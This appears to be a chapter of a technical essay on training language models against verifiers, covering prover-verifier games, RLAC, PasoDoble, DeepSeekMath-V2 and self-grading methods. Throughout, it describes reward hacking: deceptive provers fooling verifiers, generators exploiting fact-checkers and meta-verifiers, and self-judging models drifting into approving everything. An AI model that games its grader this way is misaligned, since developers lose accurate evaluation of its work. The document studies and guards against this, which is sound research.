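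In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each. The prover then trains against that verifier until its deceptive solutions score as high as its helpful ones. At the start of the next round, both models return to their original weights, and only the collection of solutions carries over. The prover therefore never inherits an exploit from the previous round, whereas the generator could when Wolf and colleagues kept its weights.

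The prover's reward took some care to design. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. The reward that worked best was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\-V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\-1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

In the deceptive role, a wrong solution that scores 0.6 above average gets a reward of 0.6, a correct one with the same score gets −0.6, and any solution scoring at or below average gets −1. Correctness therefore affects the reward only when the verifier finds a solution more convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward equal to the verifier's score for every solution that fitted its role, with a fixed penalty for the rest. With that reward, the deceptive role didn't take consistently longer to succeed in later rounds. They suspect that the two roles drifted into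 different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check mathematics.

With the better reward, later verifiers were harder to fool. Sharing weights with the helpful role might have held the deceptive one back, so the researchers also trained separate, purely deceptive provers against each verifier. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's training compute, none of these attacks after the opening round succeeded within 8,000 steps. At a thousandth, some attacks succeeded until round 4. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily, or because the settings suited it badly.

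In the human test, contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correctness, the contractors became slower and less accurate as training went on. The prover's solutions grew long, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became mostly unintelligible. With adversarial training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these about as well as they had judged the original model's solutions, which resembled human-written mathematics. The method therefore kept solutions readable while the prover's accuracy rose, but the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

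The contractors also got worse at judging deceptive solutions in later rounds. This would mean people in a hurry also struggle to spot errors that a small verifier misses, but the result comes from a pilot study that the paper describes as potentially flawed.

### RLAC and the single suspected flaw

The verifier in these games judges the whole answer, which is difficult when an answer can fail in many ways. A biography may contain thirty facts, and a program has to handle any valid input. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the verifier, called the critic, instead names one likely flaw, and an external validator checks it. If the validator confirms the flaw, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

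An answer is correct only if it passes every possible check, so its worst check decides the outcome. That gives the objective

$$\max_{\pi_g}\min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

The generator $\pi_g$ writes answer $a$ to prompt $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ proposes check $c$, and the reward $R$ is 1 if the answer passes the check. With a perfect critic, one check per answer would be enough. Suppose three of a biography's 30 facts are wrong. If the check is chosen at random, the biography passes 90% of the time, almost as often as a flawless one. If the critic picks a wrong fact 60% of the time, the biography passes only 40% of the time, so the reward distinguishes it much more clearly from a flawless one.

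At each step, the generator writes several answers per prompt and the critic names one suspected flaw in each. Direct preference optimization then makes answers that passed more probable relative to those that failed, measured against a reference copy of the generator. The critic trains the same way on several proposed flaws per answer, favouring those the validator confirms.

The validator also has to stop the critic from inventing flaws. For biographies, the critic must identify a claim it says is false and give the sentence that makes it. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, because otherwise the critic could win every time by attributing an absurd claim to the text. It then compares the claim with Wikipedia, using part of an automatic fact-checker called FactScore. For code, the critic writes a test input. The validator runs a reference solution on that input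 to get the expected output, then runs the generator's program on the same input.

In one example of what the critic learns, a program for a drawing application was supposed to enlarge a canvas but returned a blank one of the new size. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, where the bug makes no difference. The trained critic used a filled two-by-two canvas, which revealed that the program erased the drawing.

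The biography results for an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences are as follows. The FactScore column is the share of facts that are correct.

| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| ArmoRM, a fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS, which checks every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
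| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC scored slightly higher than checking every fact and needed 5.7 times fewer checks. With four-sentence biographies, it needed 4.4 times fewer. Over three runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, RLAC averaged 0.831, compared with 0.793 for checking every fact. But FactScore both supplied the training signal and measured the outcome, so a generator that had learned to exploit the fact-checker would look accurate in this table.

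RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's average across nine coding benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on the dataset's own tests raised it to 55.9, and training with a reward model raised it to 55.3. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million when training on the dataset's tests, but most of that difference came from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. RLAC ran about 96 tests per problem, compared with about 357 for the other method. The reference solutions also came from a model, and replacing that model with GPT-4o barely changed RLAC's average, which was then 56.5.

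Wu and colleagues also froze the critic, which isolates the effect of updating it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher FactScore than the updated one, 0.825 against 0.817, because the biographies became less informative. They contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while the updated critic raised the number to 21.6. The generator had learned to avoid what the frozen critic checked for, and the validator eventually ruled in the generator's favor on about 81% of that critic's proposals, compared with about 60% of the updated critic's.

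The evidence from code is weaker. The frozen critic's success rate at exposing real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the updated critic's stayed above 39%. But the generator solved only two more of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with the updated critic (93.3%) than with the frozen one (92.1%).

### An opponent that writes the questions

The opponent can also write the questions. In PasoDoble, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe as GAN-style training for language models, a Proposer writes mathematics questions with answers, and a Solver tries to answer them. The Solver earns reward when its answer matches the Proposer's. The Proposer earns more reward for questions that the Solver often gets wrong and that differ from the Proposer's recent questions, provided they are valid and well formed.

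The Proposer also supplies the answer key, and a wrong answer in the key can make a question look hard. If the Proposer writes 12 where the right answer is 14, a Solver that answers 14 every time scores zero, and the question counts as maximally difficult. PasoDoble filters out invalid and trivially easy questions, and it gives the Proposer passages of mathematical text to work from. These measures should reduce the problem, but the training uses no answers known to be correct. To limit instability, PasoDoble's offline mode freezes the Solver while the Proposer trains and stores questions, then freezes the Proposer while the Solver trains on them.

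The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.3% to 51.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 26.8% to 39.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. These benchmarks have their own answer keys, so agreement with a bad Proposer can't explain the gains. Competition between the two models may not explain all of the gains, because both models went through preliminary training before the game began and the baseline scores come from before that training. The original models also saw four worked examples in each prompt, while the trained ones saw none.

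### What ties the verifier to correctness

An adversarial verifier learns whatever its reward reinforces, so the reward has to depend on something that neither model controls. Kirchner and colleagues use known answers, and RLAC uses its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's judgments with random ones, the models still competed, but winning no longer depended on accuracy. The biographies averaged 12.8 wrong facts after training, compared with 12.1 before.

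A validator can also be exploited. If it accepts a false claim, the critic gets no reward for naming that claim, so the generator can keep making it. If it rejects a true claim, the critic is rewarded for naming it and the generator learns to leave it out. A critic can easily find such mistakes. If the validator wrongly rejects 2% of true facts, a biography with 30 true facts has about a 45% chance of containing at least one that the critic could be rewarded for naming. As the generator's real errors become rarer, these false alarms can make up a growing share of the critic's rewards. Experts should therefore grade a sample of the flaws the validator confirmed, especially late in a run, along with some claims it accepted.

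Training must also give the verifier an incentive to accept good answers, or it may learn to reject everything, as Tango's verifier did at first. The prover-verifier rounds prevent this by using equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. RLAC prevents it by requiring the critic to name a specific flaw. The same requirement would also help when one model is rewarded for writing tests that break another model's code.

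Finally, a developer should test the finished verifier against a generator that it did not train with. The developer freezes the verifier, trains a new generator solely to raise the score the verifier gives it, and checks the accepted answers against ground-truth labels. A successful attack reveals an error to fix, but a failed one is weaker evidence about the verifier, because a longer run, a stronger generator or a different reward might still succeed.

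## Putting generation and verification in one model

A developer can also use a single set of weights to write proofs and grade them. The verifier would then have whatever knowledge the generator used, and it would change along with the generator instead of falling behind. Practice in either role might improve the other. The developer would also have only one model to train.

### Access to the generator's knowledge

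A verifier can go wrong because the generator has information the verifier lacks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the remedy informed oversight, in which the overseer can work out all the information an agent has about how good its proposed action is. In one of his examples, a system makes art by copying an obscure work. A judge who has never seen the original may praise the copy, and training on the judge's opinion would then encourage plagiarism.

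The wiki entry *Informed oversight* considers letting the judge see the agent's thought processes as well as its output. The judge could then use all the agent's information, but only if it understood something about how the agent's mind works. Using one model as both generator and verifier seems to meet that condition automatically, because the verifier runs on the generator's weights.

However, sharing weights doesn't give the verifier what the generator worked out while writing a particular answer. Suppose a model multiplies 83 by 97 to get 8,051 and then claims that 8,051 is prime. If the same model later reads only the claim, it has to search for a factor, and that search would fail with numbers hundreds of digits long. Adding the working to the verifier's prompt would solve the problem in this example. But written working can leave out what determined the answer, and a generator that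 is rewarded for high grades may learn to write working that looks sound but isn't.

A model may not use everything it knows when it grades a proof. It might produce a counterexample to a false lemma when asked about it directly, yet miss the problem when the lemma appears in the middle of a long proof. Shao and colleagues observed a gap of this kind while building DeepSeekMath-V2. When they asked the generator to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a dedicated verifier easily found flaws. They started each generator from the verifier's weights, so it could probably grade proofs at first and either lost that ability during training or didn't use it.

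A model that both generates and verifies brings the same errors to both tasks. If it wrongly treats a lemma as true, it may use the lemma in its proofs and accept the lemma when grading them. A separate verifier trained on different data would have some chance of rejecting the lemma.

### A generator that aims for high grades

If sharing a model gives the verifier the generator's knowledge, it also gives the generator the verifier's knowledge, including how the verifier tends to judge, which could make exploitation easier. Kirchner and colleagues suspected something similar when a verifier as large as its prover failed to become more robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper's output is the system's training signal, and less likely when the training objective is largely independent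 of that output. Putting the helper in the same weights as the system doesn't change that incentive.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues more broadly that an agent whose aim is to get high evaluations has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes, because a plan that fools the evaluator serves that aim as well as one that deserves its rating. He gives the example of a child who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and who therefore benefits from deceiving her, unlike a child who cares about working hard. Turner thinks developers are very unlikely to train an evaluator that can withstand an agent of similar intelligence, which is what the verifier in a shared model would have to do. He recommends not building agents that aim for high evaluations.

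The argument doesn't apply to every system that learns from grades. Turner distinguishes an agent that seeks high evaluations from a model whose weights change in response to them. Training on a verifier's grades could produce a model that writes sound proofs without aiming for high grades. It can also reinforce errors that the verifier accepts, even if the model never develops that aim.

DeepSeekMath-V2 comes closer to the case Turner has in mind. Its prompt gives the generator the grading rules, and Shao and colleagues want the model to maximize its reward by reasoning deliberately about those rules. The model can then revise a proof until it finds no more flaws. If it misses circular arguments when grading its own work, it will rate a proof as improved when a circular argument replaces an obvious gap.

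One reply to Turner is that the alternative has a similar weakness. A developer who wants a model to care about sound proofs still has to instil that aim, usually by grading proofs. If the grader mistakes polish for soundness, the model may come to value polish and pursue it very effectively. Another reply is that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't find its remaining mistakes. Turner answers that an agent with roughly the right aim tries to avoid being fooled, whereas one that seeks high ratings tries to fool its evaluator. The disagreement is partly about whether a small error in an agent's aims does as much damage as a small error in its evaluator. In either case, a longer search for high-scoring answers gives the model more chances to find a mistake, so the developer needs outside grades for the answers the search selects.

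### Keeping up with the generator

A verifier that shares a model with the generator can still be out of date, even though the two are always the same version. If the model starts generating a new kind of circular proof, it needs labels to learn that these proofs are wrong, just as a separate verifier would.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether a model gets better at grading as it learns to solve problems. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems and another for judging its own answers. All the models then judged solutions written by a different model, with the following accuracy:

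| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its judgment, and the same training made the 3-billion-parameter model's judgment worse. Chen and colleagues call this a persistent asymmetry because they find that training a model to judge does improve its solving. In the largest model, though, training to solve improved judgment almost as much as training to judge did, so the asymmetry may depend on model size. The experiments included no models larger than 7 billion parameters. A developer who uses one model for both tasks can't assume that its judgment will improve along with its solving unless it is also trained to judge.

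### Whether practice in one role helps the other

An early test of mutual benefit came in 2024 from the generative verifiers of Zhang and colleagues. They trained Gemma models on examples of verdicts and examples of correct solutions together, minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$$

Each term falls as the model assigns higher probability to the corresponding examples, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the solutions. The researchers used a $\lambda$ of 1/4 for grade-school mathematics and 1/3 for simple word tasks, such as sorting a list alphabetically.

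On every task, models trained on both solutions and verdicts were better at picking correct answers from a fixed set of candidates than models trained only on verdicts. But too much weight on solutions made verification worse, and intermediate values of $\lambda$ worked best. This is probably because correct solutions contain no mistakes, so a model can learn from them what a good argument looks like but not how to spot a bad one.

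Training on written verifications as well as solutions also improved generation, increasing the share of problems for which at least one of several sampled solutions was correct. The gain was larger on the word tasks, where a program had written accurate verifications, than in mathematics, where a language model wrote them and could be wrong. The share of problems solved at least once can rise because a model's attempts become more varied, even if a typical attempt is no more accurate. The experiment used supervised learning on a fixed collection of examples, so the verifier never supplied a reward and the generator had no opportunity to exploit it.

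Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. At each step of training the model to judge answers, they had its current version answer a batch of problems, and a rule-based check labeled the answers correct or incorrect. They discarded malformed and overlong answers, along with any problem the model never got right, and chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from a range of problems. The model then judged these answers and earned reward when its verdict matched the label.

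They compared this with training to solve and with three ways of combining the two. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The table gives average solving accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Judging for 400 steps, then solving for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
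| Alternating phases of solving and judging | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained only to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained only to solve.

This result is less surprising given that, when judging, the model sees only the problem and a proposed answer, without the reasoning that produced it. An obvious way to judge the answer is to solve the problem and compare, so judging practice probably includes a good deal of solving practice. This would also explain the asymmetry, because solving practice doesn't include giving verdicts. It also suggests that less would carry over between writing and grading proofs, since a valid proof may look nothing like the one the grader would have written.

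Chen and colleagues offer a different but compatible explanation, that practice at judging teaches a model to notice mistakes in its own reasoning. They tested this by giving models partial solutions to 1,545 problems, in which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors. The models that had practised judging recovered from these errors much more often than the others, while practice at solving helped only slightly.

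The order of training also made a modest difference. Alternating the tasks beat solving alone at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. Starting with 400 steps of judging helped the two smaller models but not the largest, and mixing both tasks into every step made the largest model worse. The runs had the same number of steps, but judging practice adds computation, so solving alone might have done better with the same amount of computation.

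The comparison may also overstate the benefit of judging practice in the smallest model, because solving practice had improved that model only slightly. When the most common of 32 answers was taken as final, the model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solving practice and 55.2% after judging practice.

In all these runs, the rewards came from known answers. The model's verdicts never determined its reward for solving a problem, so it had nothing to gain from judging its own answers wrongly. The results are evidence that the two roles can help each other, but they don't show whether a shared verifier is harder to exploit.

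### The cost of a second model

Using one model for both generation and verification saves the most memory when the verifier would otherwise be a second model that is also trained. Training a 7-billion-parameter model with the Adam optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 GB, not counting the memory for processing text. Training a second model of that size doubles that. A frozen verifier needs only its weights, which take about 14 GB at two bytes each, so replacing one with a shared model saves much less.

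Sharing a model doesn't make verdicts easier to generate, since a long analysis of a proof takes as much compute whichever model writes it. It also takes away some of the developer's control. A developer with two models can return the verifier to an earlier checkpoint and keep the generator's progress. Doing this with a shared model would require loading the earlier checkpoint as a separate verifier, which loses the saving from using one model.

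### Training DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2 makes more limited use of a shared model than its description as self-verifying might suggest. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier on experts' grades. They collected 17,503 competition problems that required proofs and had an existing model write and revise solutions. Mathematicians then graded a sample of the solutions as 0, 0.5 or 1.

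For each proof, the verifier writes an analysis that lists any flaws and ends with a grade. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward for grading is

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

A verifier gets half the reward if it scores a proof 0.5 when the expert graded it 0, and no reward if its analysis is in the wrong format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full without finding a proof's real mistake. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the expert gives it a score of 0. The verifier could give the same score because of an imaginary mistake in a different step and still earn full reward. Its grades would be accurate but its feedback useless, and nothing in its training would discourage it from inventing flaws.

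Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that grades the analysis. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the flaws were real and justified the grade, and the meta-verifier learned from these examples. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, the right grade with an invented flaw can now earn nothing. The researchers also trained the verifier on the experts' grades of analyses, so that a single model could do both kinds of checking.

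The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, with no loss of grading accuracy. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the increase could come from analyses that exploit the meta-verifier. Expert grades of the analyses from before and after would be better evidence.

### Training the generator against a separate copy

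The generator starts as a copy of the trained verifier and then learns to write proofs. The verifier itself remains a separate model and supplies the reward. In each response, the generator writes a proof followed by an analysis of that proof in the verifier's format. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_Y$ is the verifier's grade for the proof. $R_Z$ depends on how closely the generator's grade for its own proof matches the verifier's, and on the quality of the generator's analysis. If the analysis gets full marks, the possible rewards include the following.

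| Verifier's grade | Generator's grade for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A correct proof earns the highest reward, but admitting failure earns more than claiming success for a bad proof. This also gives GRPO a training signal on problems the generator can't solve. Suppose four proofs all get 0 from the verifier, but two of the responses admit the flaws and two don't. Their rewards are 0.24 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1 and 0. On such problems, the generator learns to admit failure without necessarily learning to write a better proof.

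The table also shows that the generator earns reward for agreeing with the verifier even when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier wrongly accepts a circular proof, a generator that also accepts it earns 1.00, while one that correctly identifies the circularity and gives itself 0 earns 0.76. Training the generator to evaluate its own work can therefore teach it the verifier's mistakes.

### Automatic labels and the next round

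As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to find. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to speed up their work, then automated the labeling. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times. When an analysis reports a flaw, several meta-verification passes check that analysis, which counts as valid if most of them agree with it. A proof receives the lowest grade that any analysis gave it, if enough valid analyses gave that grade. If no analysis reports a valid flaw, the proof is labeled 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

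Suppose a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. With 16 analyses, the chance that at least one finds it is about 97%, and the chance that at least two do is about 86%. Training on the resulting labels can teach the verifier to find in one analysis what previously took several. But more analyses don't help with a kind of flaw that the verifier never notices, so proofs whose only flaws are of that kind get a label of 1.

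These labels replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but give no error rate. The most useful figure would be how often experts found a fatal flaw in a proof that the procedure had labeled 1.

Between rounds, the researchers use rejection fine-tuning to combine proof writing and proof grading in one set of weights. Rejection fine-tuning means sampling a model's outputs, keeping the ones that meet some standard, and training on those. The resulting model becomes the starting point for the next verifier.

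| Stage | Starting weights | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, opening round | A general reasoning model | Experts' grades and the meta-verifier |
| Generator, every round | That round's verifier | That round's verifier, as a separate model |
| Verifier, later rounds | The model that combines both abilities | Labels from experts or the automatic procedure, with meta-verification |

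DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps its verifier fixed during each generator stage. Updates meant for proof-writing therefore can't make that verifier more lenient, which can happen when a model being trained also grades itself. The generator can still exploit the verifier's mistakes until the next round. A mistake can also survive consolidation if the generator has learned to approve of it and those approvals pass the filter. Shao and colleagues don't plot the verifier's grades against experts' grades during generator training, so their results don't show how much exploitation occurred within a stage.

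### Competition results

The final model performs both roles at test time. In the simpler of two methods, it writes a proof, evaluates it, and revises it until it gives itself a perfect grade or runs out of attempts. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), average proof quality rose as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. When the model used its own grades to choose the best of 32 final proofs for each problem, its choices scored well above the average proof. The final verifier scored the proofs in both cases, so these results may overstate the improvement. It also scored a comparison on 91 easier problems, which may likewise overstate DeepSeekMath-V2's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

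For the hardest problems, the model starts with 64 proofs and analyzes each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report flaws, and writes a revised proof for each pair, which gives 512 new proofs. Analyzing each of these 64 times would take another 32,768 analyses per round. The search can run for up to 16 rounds but stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. At this scale, using a single model saves memory, but checking proofs takes most of the computation.

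Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs from this search. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved four of six and received partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90.

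The expert grades are much better evidence than the verifier's own scores. The search selected proofs that passed the verifier, which would have exposed serious weaknesses in it, and most of the selected proofs were still correct. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified real flaws in its proofs. We can't tell from these results how much sharing weights contributed, because Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable system whose generator and verifier started from separate weights.

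### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek also combined separately trained abilities in its later V4 models. According to the model card, DeepSeek trained expert models in different domains with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged their abilities into a single model through on-policy distillation. In that method, the single model writes text and learns to match the probabilities the experts assign to it.

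Secondary accounts suggest that V4 also graded its own work during training. PulseAugur's *DeepSeek-V4 trains with novel routing and reward methods*, a summary written by a language model, describes a generative reward model in which V4 itself judges complex tasks. Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, reports that this method replaced conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks, and that it needs less human annotation but still requires evaluation data with rubrics. Anyone citing V4 as an example of a shared model should first check these claims against DeepSeek's technical report.

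Those descriptions omit the most important details. "The model itself" could mean a frozen copy, which would be a fixed verifier, or the weights being trained. They also leave unclear whether the judge was trained on experts' grades or on its own verdicts, and whether an external judge's scores rose along with the reward.

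## When training the generator also changes its judge

A model that grades its own work during training can use either a frozen copy of itself or its current weights. The frozen copy is a fixed verifier, so the generator can raise its reward only by writing answers that the copy scores highly, whether or not they deserve it. If the model uses its current weights, an update meant for the generator can also change how the model scores answers, an unintended effect called judge rewriting. The reward may then rise because the model has become more lenient.

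### Two ways to raise the reward

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that the same model gives the answer. The expected reward on the problem is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r_\theta(x,y)$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in both factors, so the product rule gives a gradient with two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{scoring}}$$

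The generation term makes high-scoring answers more probable, while the scoring term raises the scores of the answers the model already writes. With a fixed verifier, the scoring term is zero because the scores don't depend on the weights being trained.

Suppose 40% of a model's proofs are correct, and the model accepts 90% of its correct proofs and 20% of its wrong ones. Its average reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.48. The table compares two ways to raise this average.

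| | Correct proofs | Accepts correct proofs | Accepts wrong proofs | Reward | Wrong share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 90% | 20% | 0.48 | 25% |
| Better proofs | 50% | 90% | 20% | 0.55 | 18% |
| More lenient scoring | 40% | 95% | 35% | 0.59 | 36% |

More lenient scoring gives the larger reward without improving any proofs. A model that accepted everything would earn a reward of 1 with 60% of its proofs wrong. With the original scoring, even a generator that never made a mistake would earn only 0.90. Fully optimizing this objective therefore leads to a verifier that accepts every proof.

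The reward curve rises in both cases, but a developer can distinguish them by saving the original proofs and scoring them again later. The original proofs still average 0.48 if only the newer proofs have improved, but 0.59 if the scoring has become more lenient.

### The side effect of a generator update

Standard GRPO already omits the scoring term, because it treats the grades as constants and changes only the probabilities of the sampled answers. A developer can reintroduce the term by accident, for example by having the model write a proof and its grade in one response and using that grade as the reward. GRPO would then make the model more likely to write a high grade, as well as the proof.

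Removing the scoring term doesn't hold the scores still, because the generator's update moves the weights that produce them. For a small update $\Delta\theta$, the score of any answer $y'$ to any problem $x'$ changes by approximately

$$r_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(x',y')-r_\theta(x',y')\approx\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x',y')\cdot\Delta\theta$$

This dot product multiplies the change in each weight by the score's sensitivity to that weight, then adds the results. Suppose an update raises weight $w_1$ by 0.02 and lowers weight $w_2$ by 0.01. If a circular proof's score has sensitivities of 3 and 1, it rises by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. If a sound proof's score has sensitivities of −1 and 2, it falls by 0.04. The update has made the verifier worse at telling the two proofs apart, although no part of the objective was meant to have that effect.

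The dot product can have either sign, so a generator update could also make the verifier stricter or more accurate. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO therefore doesn't favour general leniency, but it doesn't correct a drift in the scores either. If making circular proofs more probable also raises their scores, the next update reinforces them more strongly, so the drift can grow.

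*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains how small effects of this kind can add up across problems. In its simplified setting, a model's preference between two answers to problem $i$ is $u_i+\lambda v$, where $u_i$ is specific to that problem and $v$ is shared by all problems. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives the signal from every problem. Ding's examples of $v$ include a format preference and a bias towards one answer token. A general tendency to answer "Yes" when grading also seems to fit.

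Ding tested the theory on a small transformer that was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. Changing the output layer to remove the shared direction prevented the model from collapsing onto one answer for every problem, and restoring the direction brought the collapse back. This supports the claim that shared weights can spread an error across problems, but the experiment had no separate grading prompt, so it didn't measure how training the generator changes its judge.

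### A language model that graded its own checklists

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Cohere's Command R7B on prompts with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verifier answered each question about a response, and the reward grew with the share of checklist items the response passed. In the self-verification runs, the model being trained was also the verifier.

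The researchers measured progress on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, so the score doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

With no safeguards, training on the model's own verdicts lowered its IFEval score from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost every item whether or not the response satisfies it. They give two reasons for it. The model may be overconfident about the responses it finds easiest to write, and the shared objective doesn't distinguish better responses from more lenient verdicts. The second reason concerns the scoring term, so if the run trained only the responses, as the full algorithm does in its generator update, the leniency would have to come from the side effect of that training on the verifier instead.

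Another run used a frozen copy of the initial model as the verifier. IFEval was 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it started. The copy was apparently too weak to improve the generator, but it didn't cause a collapse. The two runs suggest that changes to the verifier caused much of the damage. The comparison would be stronger if the runs had been the same length and the researchers had reported how the model's verdicts on a fixed set of responses changed.

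The Soft-SVeRL method adds four safeguards. These include having the model give several verdicts on each item, which evens out random errors, and rewarding it for matching known labels when it practises grading.

The model also practices through replay, in which it grades its own recent responses again. The labels come from its earlier votes. A response becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and a negative one if at most 37.5% were. The method discards responses in between, which with eight votes are those with four or five "yes" votes.

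The remaining safeguard is a penalty on "yes" votes. It applies to responses that failed at least one checklist item, and within those responses to every item that received any "yes" vote. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}+\lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}-\lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

where $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for the responses, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ is the reward for grading labeled and replayed examples correctly, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ is the rate of "yes" votes on the selected items.

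The known labels are the only safeguard that adds information from outside the model, since replay repeats the verifier's consistent mistakes. The penalty never applies to a response on which every item passed, so it has to work before the verifier collapses into approving everything. It can also penalize correct verdicts, because a response that fails one requirement may satisfy all the others. That may be why a weaker penalty worked better.

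| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 0 | 73.89% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.83% |
| The model itself, with known labels, three votes and a penalty weight of 0.5 | 100 | 74.77% |
| Same, with a penalty weight of 0.1 | 100 | 75.56% |
| The model itself, with known labels, replay, three votes and the penalty | 100 | 76.27% |
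| Same, with eight votes | 100 | 77.02% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 200 / 500 | 82.41% / 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 200 / 500 | 84.00% / 85.00% |
| Rule-based checks | 200 / 500 | 87.20% / 88.92% |

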